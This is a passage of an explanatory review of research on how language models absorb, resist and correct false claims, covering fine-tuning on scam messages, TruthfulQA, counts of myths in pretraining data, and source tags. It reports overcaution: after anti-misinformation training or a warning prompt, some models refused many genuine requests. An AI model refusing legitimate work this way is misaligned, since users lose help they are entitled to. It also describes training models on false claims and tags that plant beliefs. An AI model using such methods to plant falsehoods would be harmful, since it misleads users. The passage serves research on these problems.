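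In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to both false and genuine messages. The models could use simulated tools to do what the messages asked, such as making payments or submitting passwords. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 249 invented false messages paired with refusals and 249 genuine messages paired with the requested actions. They trained control models for equally long on genuine messages only. They then tested every model on 204 archived scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests. In the results below, the models had to rate a message's credibility before the user asked them to act on it.

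| Model | Fine-tuning | Acted on false messages (%) | Completed genuine requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 77.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine messages only | 97.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine and false messages | 27.3 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 86.8 | 97.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Genuine messages only | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Genuine and false messages | 15.5 | 83.9 |

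Llama learned to be selective. Its rate of acting on false messages was 70 percentage points lower than the control's, while its completion rate for genuine requests was only 3 points lower. Gemma resisted even more of the false messages but also failed to complete about one in six genuine requests, so part of its gain came from acting on fewer messages of either kind.

The controls also show that fine-tuning on genuine messages alone made both models easier to fool. If the truthful data in Raza and colleagues' mixture had a similar effect, comparing with an untouched model understates the benefit of including the false claims.

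Some of the caution depended on asking the models for a credibility rating. Without that question, the fine-tuned Llama acted on 70.9 percent of the false messages and Gemma on 43.8 percent, and both completed about 99 percent of the genuine requests. Llama's results also varied so much between training runs that its improvement over the control could have been due to chance.

Prompts can produce the same problem without training. Kanaan and colleagues found that a short warning about misinformation reduced the share of false messages that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29 to 7 percent, but also reduced the share of genuine requests it completed from 89 to 48 percent. In a test with only false messages, the warning would have looked like a clear success.

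In these experiments, a model often cannot check the messages against anything it has learned. A model can recognize a suspicious request for a password without any relevant facts, but it needs facts about the brain to reject the brain myth while accepting true claims about the brain.

### Correcting an error at the start of an answer

A habit of correcting can help when a model already has the relevant knowledge. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, gave models math problems along with false equations that supposedly helped solve them. They scored each model only on problems it had solved without the equations, so a wrong answer usually meant the equations had misled it.

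They first tested when a correction helps most by inserting one at different points in the reasoning of three Llama models. Corrections worked best at the start. Putting the right equations in the first step raised the 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 38 to 77 percent. Later corrections helped less, and in the smallest model, a correction after the first tenth of the reasoning could leave accuracy lower than no correction. This makes sense, since a late correction cannot change the steps the model has already written.

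Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the answer opened by identifying each false equation and giving the right one.

| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy without false equations (%) | Accuracy with false equations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.03 | 85.64 |
| Told to correct errors | 96.13 | 88.21 |
| Fine-tuned | 95.31 | 95.11 |
| Fine-tuned and told to correct errors | 95.71 | 95.68 |

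Telling the original model to correct errors helped a little, and fine-tuning removed almost all of the remaining damage. Since the model could already solve these problems, the training must mainly have changed how it used its knowledge.

The fine-tuned model attempted a correction every time it received false equations, but only 80.37 percent of its corrections were right, even when it also had the instruction. All its training examples contained errors, so it may have learned to object to equations whether or not they were wrong. Testing it on correct equations would show how often it tries to correct those too. Its accuracy without false equations fell by about 3 points, which suggests that the training slightly reduced its performance on ordinary problems.

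### Corrected posts about the bushfires

Paired corrections teach a model how to reply. Tian and Rizoiu instead trained models on corrected statements as ordinary text, which is closer to pretraining. In their bushfire experiment, models trained on corrected versions of the false Facebook posts asserted arson arrests in 3 of 36 answers, compared with 15 for models trained on the original posts.

The corrected posts seem to have stated the true account in place of the myth, without repeating the myth to deny it, so this probably wasn't a test of refutations. In the terms used in research on human readers, they gave the fact alone. Tian and Rizoiu describe the corrections as changing both the number of people and the legal wording, and they excluded the one post in their sample that rebutted the claim. The 3 answers out of 36 are therefore not evidence on whether mentioning a myth is safe or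 harmful.

Models trained on the corrected posts learned the wording better than the number. They often wrote, correctly, that police had charged people over fires allegedly lit deliberately, but gave the number as 14 instead of 24. They gave an incorrect number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as models trained on the false posts (17). Models trained on neutral text did so in 2.

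Tian and Rizoiu then separated the two errors in the original posts, the inflated number and the claim that these were arson arrests. They wrote passages with every combination of the two and collected 12 answers for each.

| What the training passages said | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving the figure 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
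| 183 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models could learn either error without the other, so a correction that changed only the number would leave the arson story in place. Searching a model's answers for "183" would also miss much of the problem, because only 7 of the 15 answers that asserted arson arrests in the main experiment gave that number. Others mentioned 13, 18 or 133 arrests.

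Tian and Rizoiu compare this to the continued influence effect, in which people hold on to a causal explanation after it has been corrected. But these models were trained on the false posts and never on corrections of them, so the experiment shows which parts of a false story a model learns but doesn't test which parts remain after a correction.

### Correcting a model that has already learned the falsehood

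Tian and Rizoiu studied later correction using false statements about capital cities and a game called Guess the Capital. The game has eight cards, each naming a city, and one of these cities is the capital of a given country. A fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cities, which the question names. The model answers from memory, without seeing the full set of cards.

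Each city has its own pattern of right answers. If the capital is Paris, for example, the right answer is yes whenever Paris is among the four cities. The program picks the city whose pattern best matches the model's seven answers. Any two patterns differ on four questions, so the program still picks the right city if the model makes one mistake. Random guessing would win one game in eight, or 12.5 percent.

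In the harsher version of the experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced all the true statements about 11 countries' capitals in the training data with false ones, then trained the model further on the true statements. They repeated this three times with different countries. After the correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of direct comparisons but won only 10.8 percent of games. Models that received the same correction but had never trained on the false statements won 88.4 percent.

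After the correction, the models' answers to the yes-or-no questions were nearly random. They said that the capital was among the four cities 50.1 percent of the time when it was and 49.0 percent of the time when it wasn't. They chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. These results don't suggest that the false capitals were still influencing the models. Before the correction, the models had won 81.1 to 93.5 percent of games, so they could still play after the false training. The combination of false training and later correction destroyed that ability, for reasons that Tian and Rizoiu do not identify.

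This result may also be unusual. The researchers tried nine combinations of model and type of fact, and dropped six because the models won too few games before false training. In two of the remaining three, some of the clean models also played poorly after the correction, so the researchers could not attribute poor play to the earlier falsehoods. Only one combination, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B tested on capitals, gave a clear result.

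The milder version is closer to real training data, which rarely contains a myth without the truth. The model was trained on 465 true statements about each country's capital alongside 1,000 false ones. After the correction, it preferred the true capital in 98.8 percent of direct comparisons and won 82.7 percent of games, down from 88.8 percent before. The correction sometimes lowered its win rate more than it lowered that of clean models and sometimes less, so there was no consistent sign of lasting damage to its play.

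The falsehoods did not fade without the correct statements. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that did not mention these countries, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The correction fixed most of the direct answers, but the false capitals remained easier to elicit. When explicitly told to use the false capital, the corrected models chose it in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for clean models that had received the same correction.

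## How often misconceptions appear in pretraining data and whether models endorse them

In a fine-tuning experiment, the researcher decides how many documents assert a false claim and how many correct it. Nobody decides this for pretraining on web text, where a model learns from whatever mixture of assertions, refutations and correct statements people have written. The mixture differs from myth to myth.

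### TruthfulQA and the larger models that did worse

In 2021, *TruthfulQA* tested whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover 38 subjects, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful. The best model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access answered 94 percent of a sample of 250 questions truthfully.

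Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The researchers called false answers that are likely in the training text "imitative falsehoods". A larger model predicts that text more accurately, including the false claims in it.

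The choice of questions could also explain the result, because the researchers tried out candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. But the GPT-Neo/J family, which played no part in choosing the questions, showed the same trend. Its largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions, so difficulty with the form of the questions cannot explain much of the trend. This evidence all comes from the models' answers, so it supports the link to training text only indirectly.

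Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest and that even base models seemed to improve with size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human level on a new version that offers one true and one false answer. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so much of the improvement probably comes from training after pretraining. FutureAGI's *What Is TruthfulQA?*, a software vendor's glossary entry from May 2026, reports scores above 85 percent on one multiple-choice version for models such as Claude Opus 4.7.

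Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate what a model knows, because the wording of many answers reveals whether they are correct. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found a similar weakness in the two-choice version. A classifier fitted to that version's 1,580 answers, using only surface features such as length and hedging, told true answers from false ones 68.9 percent of the time.

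Most of the signal came from negation. According to *Judging by the Cover*, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. A model that tends to say "no" would therefore score higher. However, style probably does not explain most of the differences between models, since 14 models kept nearly the same ranking on a cleaned set of 476 pairs where the classifier did little better than chance.

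### Counting pages that mention two things together

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in the training text that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The model BLOOM-176B answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 percent when around 10,000 did.

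Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder, since human annotators who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply lowered accuracy on questions that had originally had many of them, which suggests that the model had answered them correctly because of those documents.

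Frequent mentions can also produce wrong answers. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often pairs of words appear in the same document in the Pile, the open text collection GPT-J was trained on. Asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J answered Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, instead of Nokia, which appears with it in 1,744. In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did, rising to 95 percent for the facts whose correct answers were rarest. Larger models and fine-tuned models made fewer errors overall, but they too did worst on facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together.

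A fact's share of the writing about its subject also seems to matter. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) measured the fraction of documents mentioning a subject that also mention the correct answer. Among facts with similar raw counts, models did better when this fraction was higher.

None of these counts records what a document says about the pair. This matters little for ordinary facts, because few people write pages denying that Dante was born in Florence. In the news articles that Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed, only about 2 percent of the events with a definite label were marked as not having happened. The counts are still noisy. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, 27 percent contained some useful information, and the rest contained none.

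Counting the pages that contain a famous myth's words, without checking what they say about the myth, can suggest the opposite of the truth, because refutations contain those words too. If most of the pages are refutations, a high count mostly measures how often people have debunked the myth.

A model might still learn the association from those refutations without relying on the claim when it reasons. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that fine-tuned models tend to learn which words appear together more readily than the fact that connects them. Learning the word associations helped models answer simple questions but not reason from the fact, and the two kinds of learning affected different layers of the model. A refutation could therefore make "10 percent" a more likely answer to a direct question without leading the model to assume that most of the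 brain is idle when it plans a brain operation.

### Counting assertions and denials separately

Separating assertions from denials takes a search, a sample and someone or something to read the sample. Suppose that a search of an open collection finds 50,000 pages containing both "brain" and "10 percent". In many of them the two terms have nothing to do with each other, so the next step is to check how often they appear close together, say within 200 characters. A reader then sorts 100 of the pages where they do into assertions, denials and everything else, such as a film review that mentions the idea without judging it. The estimate is:

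assertions ≈ pages with both terms × share with the terms close together × share of the sample that asserts the claim

The table applies this to a famous myth and a neglected one, using invented numbers.

| | Famous myth | Neglected myth |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with both terms | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Share with the terms close together | 40% | 80% |
| Sample of 100: assert, deny, neither | 18, 54, 28 | 60, 15, 25 |
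| Estimated assertions | 3,600 | 960 |
| Estimated denials | 10,800 | 240 |
| Estimated neutral or unclear mentions | 5,600 | 400 |
| Assertions as a share of assertions and denials | 25% | 80% |

In raw counts, the famous myth appears 25 times as often as the neglected one and is asserted almost four times as often. But among pages that take a position, most reject the famous myth and most support the neglected one. The 25 percent comes from only 72 sampled pages, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 36 percent.

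Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) used this method in *Diagnosing our datasets* on 12 disputed medical claims in three open collections of training text, with GPT-4o sorting the documents. In Dolma, the largest collection, denials outnumbered assertions for nine of the 12 claims. This fits Koopman and Zuccon's suggestion about why models endorse few popular myths. The table gives some of the Dolma results.

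| Claim | Share of assertions | Estimated documents asserting it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

The autism claim had by far the most supporting documents, but its share of assertions implies that roughly 100,000 other documents opposed it. The last two claims had the same number of supporting documents but almost opposite shares. When Jia and colleagues asked directly whether there was evidence for the microchip claim, all four general chat models they tested denied it. None of the three whose training text could be inspected denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the highest shares of assertions.

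The apparent evidence that the share matters more than the number of supporting documents depends heavily on a few striking cases. Across all 12 claims, endorsement had a correlation of 0.28 with the share and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. With so few claims, a correlation would have to reach almost 0.6 to be statistically significant. The models had also received further training as assistants, which may have taught them to reject some of the claims regardless of the mixture on the web.

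The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Jia and colleagues asked whether there was evidence for a claim, the general models denied the claim in 85 percent of their answers and supported it in 10 percent. When the question took the claim for granted, as in "How do vaccines contain microchips?", they denied it in 54 percent and supported it in 31 percent. The training text was the same, so no single count taken from it can predict whether a model will endorse a myth.

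Even a careful count by stance leaves out details that affect training. It groups refutations that open with the bare myth with those that open with a denial, although only an opening denial can affect how the model predicts the myth's words. It counts copies of the same page separately, and Jia and colleagues found a great many duplicated and low-quality documents. A search for the myth's terms also misses pages that state the truth without mentioning the myth, such as an article on brain scans that omits the 10 percent figure.

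### Training on right and wrong answers in equal numbers

True and false claims in web text differ in who makes them and how, as well as in how common they are, so web text cannot show which a model would prefer if both were equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed these differences by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. The main dataset contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution in the same format. Nothing in the text indicated which was correct.

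In one version, the errors were random, so the wrong solution to one problem did not help predict the wrong solution to another. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem came from the same false rule.

Such experiments usually test whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this test can make a model look biased toward the truth when it isn't. Suppose that a problem has ten possible errors and that the model merely matches the frequencies in its training text, giving 50 percent probability to the correct solution and 50 percent to wrong ones. If it cannot predict which error will appear, each error gets 5 percent. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any single error, even though the model is equally likely to be right or wrong.

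He therefore added up the probabilities of every error that could have occurred:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50 percent on this measure, no matter how many errors are possible. The table compares this measure with the usual test, with all figures in percentages.

| Parameters | Random errors: correct share | Random errors: usual test | Consistent false rule: correct share |
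|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

With random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0 percent of the probability to the correct solutions, a modest preference for the truth. On a second dataset, constructed differently, the share was 59.4 percent. The smaller models' low figures do not mean that they preferred errors, because small models also assign some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, and the total includes these. In a related test with no false solutions in training, the correct share was 99.7 percent for the largest model and 64.1 percent for the smallest.

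When the false rule was consistent, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. The shares are slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. On problems with equally long solutions, the largest model's share was 49.3 percent.

The mixture mattered a great deal when the errors were consistent. The models assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of comparisons when 80 percent did. Random errors were much less damaging. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 20 percent, but it received 36.1 percent.

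In a further experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors fixed and changed only the method of choosing among them for the training text. When the choice was random, the correct share was between 54.5 and 56.8 percent. When a visible digit in the problem determined the error, so that the model could learn to predict it, the share fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 percent. The saved results don't show whether the model moved towards the false answers or only became less confident in the correct ones. The correct solution was still more probable than the error determined by the digit. At 474 million parameters, it had 65.1 percent of their combined probability.

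Krestnikov originally explained the preference by compression. Random errors take more information to describe than a correct method, so a model that learns compact descriptions should favor the method. He withdrew the two experiments that had seemed to support this, because the effects largely disappeared once he counted all the possible errors. The model also favored the truth over one consistent but wrong rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. The correct share against this rule was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters. Making an error consistent therefore does not always stop a model from preferring the truth, and it is unclear what made this rule different.

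The measure works only if a researcher can list every possible error, which is rarely feasible for ordinary text. However, Krestnikov tested one simple case by replacing each name in Wikipedia paragraphs with a consistent substitute, such as "Japan" for "France". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true paragraph in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of comparisons, again close to chance. All of these models are far smaller than the ones people use, and most of the evidence comes from artificial mathematics.

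### What this means for popular myths

Popular myths resemble the consistent errors. People who misremember the year of a treaty give many different years, but people who repeat the brain myth nearly all say 10 percent. Suppose 100 pages answer each question and half are wrong. If the wrong pages about the treaty are split evenly among ten years, the correct year appears on 50 pages and each wrong year on only five. For the brain question, the true answer and a single false one each appear on 50 pages. Adding more pages in the same proportions would leave those two answers tied.

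The brain myth only partly resembles Krestnikov's false rules. It is one claim that many sources repeat, whereas the rules produced wrong answers to thousands of problems. Real web text also contains signs of which answer is correct, and refutations are among the most explicit.

How a model learns from refutations can therefore determine whether most of the relevant pages support the myth or the truth. In the invented example of the famous myth, 3,600 pages assert it and 10,800 deny it. If training on a denial mainly strengthens the association between "brain" and "10 percent", all 14,400 pages support the myth. If it mainly teaches the model to reject the claim, pages supporting the truth outnumber the others three to one. Jia and colleagues' results suggest that, for direct questions, learning to reject the claim usually has the stronger effect, at least in models that have also been trained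 as assistants. Their results for questions that assume the claim is true suggest that models learn the association too.

The myths most likely to mislead a model may therefore be those that few people have refuted, rather than the best-known ones. A developer who ranked claims by the number of supporting documents would start with vaccines and autism. Ranking them by the share of mentions that assert the claim would put magnet therapy and fluoride first, and the models failed to deny those claims.

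## Source tags and metadata in training data

Web pages rarely come with reliability ratings, but some sources are wrong much more often than others. A model that learned which sources are reliable could train on an unreliable site's account of the brain myth without endorsing the myth. Disclaimers mostly failed to keep models from endorsing plausible claims. Labels seem to work better when other training text shows whether text with a given label tends to be accurate, although most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial data.

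### Random tags that came to mark reliable sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used tags that had no meaning of their own. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, and replaced most of the names with random aliases. Short "definitions" linked the aliases to the real names. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the rest of the training text about the alias, and definitions with the second never did. The table shows the design with invented tags.

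| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, definition | kvqzrt xyz Cleopatra | wmxjhp abc Socrates |
| First stage, question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | Where did abc live? The UK |
| Second stage, definition only | kvqzrt bgn Darwin | wmxjhp qwe Curie |
| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

Every definition and every question was a separate training document, so the model had to connect them across documents. In the second stage, it trained on definitions of new aliases but no questions about them. A model that fully absorbed these definitions would answer "scientist" to both test questions.

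The model answered in line with the new definitions more often when those definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant, based on 20 training runs. The gap was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, although it got fewer of these questions right overall.

The second stage had no questions to answer, so the model could not lower its training error by ignoring the definitions tagged as unreliable. It learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had changed what the model learned from a definition beyond its wording.

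In Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The researchers expected this, because a model can detect a wrong definition only if it has learned relevant facts, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. A much smaller model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak version of the effect, so it does not require pretraining on ordinary text.

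The effect also depended on word order. On direct questions about names, it appeared only when the real name came last in the definition. When the alias came after the name, the model could hardly answer these questions, which fits earlier findings that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Putting the tag at the end, after the alias and the name, removed the effect on these questions and weakened it on the others. This suggests that refutations may work less well when they state the myth first and deny it afterwards, though a six-character tag is a much simpler signal than a written denial.

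The tags influenced the model even when they were not perfectly accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often each tag matched the quality of the definition, and at 50 percent the model ignored the tags, as it should. At 95 percent it relied on the tag more than on the evidence about each alias, absorbing wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable one. A model that learned to rely on sources in this way might absorb a myth because a good encyclopedia had repeated it.

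The researchers have only a partial explanation. After the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag moved the weights in a direction closer to the one that would have helped the model answer questions about that alias. The effect weakened with more examples per training step, as their theory predicts, but the model's general performance also fell. A simple classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity which tag a definition had carried, at least in the standard word order. The model therefore probably does not look up the tag when it answers, and the tag seems to matter mainly during training.

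Some second-stage definitions had a third tag that the model had never encountered. The model answered direct questions about names better when the definitions had this new tag than when they had the reliable one, which does not fit the explanation that it simply learned to rely on the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one. Each familiar tag had already preceded about 1,000 other names, which could have made it harder for the model to associate new names with that tag. The model may also treat unfamiliar sources as reliable by default and have mostly learned to discount the unreliable one.

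In a side experiment closer to an ordinary refutation, the researchers skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived. So a negation that the model had seen many times in pretraining made no clear difference on questions that required using the information. However, the model may have learned too little about attributes from either kind of statement for a difference to appear.

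### Why credible names made little difference

*Believe It or Not* looked for a similar effect in realistic documents and found almost none. The researchers rewrote their articles supporting false claims in four ways, including one version that cited well-known, credible people and institutions, one that cited believable invented ones, and one that removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. Models trained on these three endorsed the claims about equally.

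The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, which lowered endorsement on some tests. The drop was largest on a test that used highly technical descriptions, so a mismatch in style between the articles and the test could be responsible. The rewriting also made many articles more generic, and the researchers could not tell which change caused the drop.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments compared different kinds of sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared a reliable source with one that was always wrong. The sources in the rewritten articles ranged from famous experts to nobody in particular, but none were discredited. If models treat unknown sources much like good ones, as the result with the unfamiliar tag suggests, removing the experts should change little.

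The articles also agreed with one another. Tens of thousands of them supported the same claim, whereas the source of a claim should matter most when sources disagree. In a related test, *Believe It or Not* improved poor articles in different ways. Making them more consistent with the description of the false world, or more direct in supporting it, raised endorsement substantially, but making them more realistic raised it much less. In the experiment with tags, by contrast, the model had a single definition for each new alias, repeated ten times, so the tag could make more of a difference.

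Models may also be poor judges of real sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) put claims from different sources in the prompt and measured how far models changed their answers. The change correlated only 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at taking the source's reliability into account.

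When the prompt required models to rate each source first, the change in their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46 but with the source's measured reliability at only 0.089. The models were therefore partly following their own judgments, which were often wrong. This experiment tested prompts, not training, but it suggests that a respected institution's name may be a much weaker signal to a model than a tag that always means the same thing.

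### Labels in pretraining

Developers can also label the text used in pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a method called conditional training. A classifier scored every sentence for offensiveness, and the researchers used the score to put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before the sentence. The model trained on all the text, including the markers. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker.

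The model trained with markers produced output with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without them. It could learn from offensive text without imitating it, and it did about as well as the ordinary model on general tests. The method also reduced personal information and badly formatted code, although removing the bad examples worked better for code. The models were very small, with 124 million parameters, and none of the tasks involved factual truth.

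Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether labels affect how many facts a model stores. They trained models on invented biographies. The useful eighth of the text described people who appeared 100 times each, and the rest was "junk" about people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. The junk cut the useful knowledge the model stored by as much as a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the loss was only a factor of 2, and when each of these labeled biographies appeared 300 times, there was no loss.

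Without being told what the token meant, the model learned to prioritize remembering the text after it because that text was repeated often. The token marked repeated text, whether or not it was true. Popular myths are also repeated often, so a model could learn in the same way to prioritize remembering text from a site full of them.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to ordinary web text. For the first 90 percent of training, they placed the address of the source website before each document. They excluded the address from the training error because early experiments had suggested that learning to predict addresses slightly hurt performance. They left out the addresses for the last 10 percent of training so that the model would also work without them.

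A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens this way. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 percent with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the first model scored 38.5 percent and the ordinary model 35.2 percent after 160 billion tokens. This is weak evidence that source labels protect against myths, because each result comes from a single training run and the ordinary model reached 37.8 percent with more data.

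Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, so the model only needed a marker showing which documents came from the same place, not a recognizable site name. This fits the results with random tags, whose meaning also came entirely from the rest of the training text.

The model did learn to associate web addresses with something like reliability. Gao and colleagues put different addresses before commonsense questions. The trained model answered 60.9 percent correctly with the address of a trivia website, 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, and 54.7 percent with no address. Evidently, the model could answer some questions correctly that it got wrong when the address suggested a worse source.

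Other labels have had mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that source addresses sped up training but labels for quality, topic and format did not. Topic and format labels were still useful for steering what the model wrote. A later paper, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, concluded that the quality labels had failed because they were too coarse. A three-level score for educational value made no difference, but with a score at least ten times finer, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched the ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Full addresses did equally well, and combining them with the finer score gave no further benefit by the end of training.

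A label that says only "debunked" or "supported" is even coarser than one with three levels. It could still be useful, since the markers that Korbak and colleagues used also had only two values and greatly changed what their models wrote. A label for myths mainly needs to help the model learn what to imitate, which is a different benefit from learning faster.

Developers usually discard source addresses when they convert web pages to plain text. *MAPLE* (2026) argues for keeping them, after finding that including addresses and locations when pretraining on news gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of adding the same details to the prompt. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report of a large, openly available model, describes labelling each document with its type, language, domain and source. The model first trained to predict the labels along with the text, and later trained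 only on the text, because the developers reasoned that by then it had learned how to use the labels.

### A tag whose contents the model believes

Sutradhar and Roger taught a model to treat a tag as a statement of fact by placing a tag with a claim in it above each training document. One tag stated that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared, and the article below it was a farewell to the storm. They wanted a single model that would believe any new claim in the tag, so that researchers would not have to train a separate model for each false belief they studied.

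The number of different claims in training mattered most. After training on only 100 claims, the model acted on new claims without mentioning the prompt in 65 percent of responses to simple questions, compared with 86 percent after training on 10,000. Adding documents about each claim helped less. In a smaller experiment with 40 claims, going from 1 to 500 documents per claim raised the rate only from 21 to 32 percent. Perhaps a model can lower its training error by memorizing each claim when there are few, but learning a general rule about the tag works better when there are thousands.

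The resulting model could reason from absurd claims. One test placed two claims in the tag, that New York City is the capital of Canada and that it lies in the Himalayas, then asked for the altitude of Canada's capital. On questions like this, the model used many kinds of false claims nearly as often as models trained specifically on documents about them, but it gave up the claims more readily than those models when a user objected.

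Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into related words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up about as rarely for false claims in the tag as for true claims, but they came up much more often in the original model.

Some documents in the training data had true claims in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The data also included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim, and the model learned to answer these normally. Without such examples, the model began to mention the tag when it should not have.

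This experiment shows that a model can learn a general rule about a label and apply it to new claims. But the rule concerns how the model uses text in its prompt. The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment affected what the model retained after training, when the tags were no longer there. A label for debunked claims must also affect what the model retains, because users who ask about the brain will not type the label first.

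### Labelling a debunked claim

A labelled article about the brain myth might look like this:

> Status: debunked
>
> Most people use only 10 percent of their brains. A few minutes of mental exercise a day can activate the rest.

If the developer follows Gao and colleagues, the first line serves only as context, and the training error is computed on the rest. On its own, such a document is just an article with a short disclaimer, and the experiments with disclaimers suggest that the model would learn the myth from it.

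The label gains a useful meaning only if the model also trains on other text that shows what the label predicts. The label should appear on many other claims that other documents contradict, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space. The model also needs articles labelled "supported" whose claims agree with the rest of the text. In the experiment with random tags, each tag marked the definitions of about 1,000 people, and the model trained on five questions about each person. Ordinary text would provide much less orderly evidence.

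Refutations elsewhere in the training data could supply some of that evidence. A page explaining that astronauts cannot easily see the Great Wall would help show that claims labelled "debunked" are false. Filtering out every page that mentions a myth would remove this evidence.

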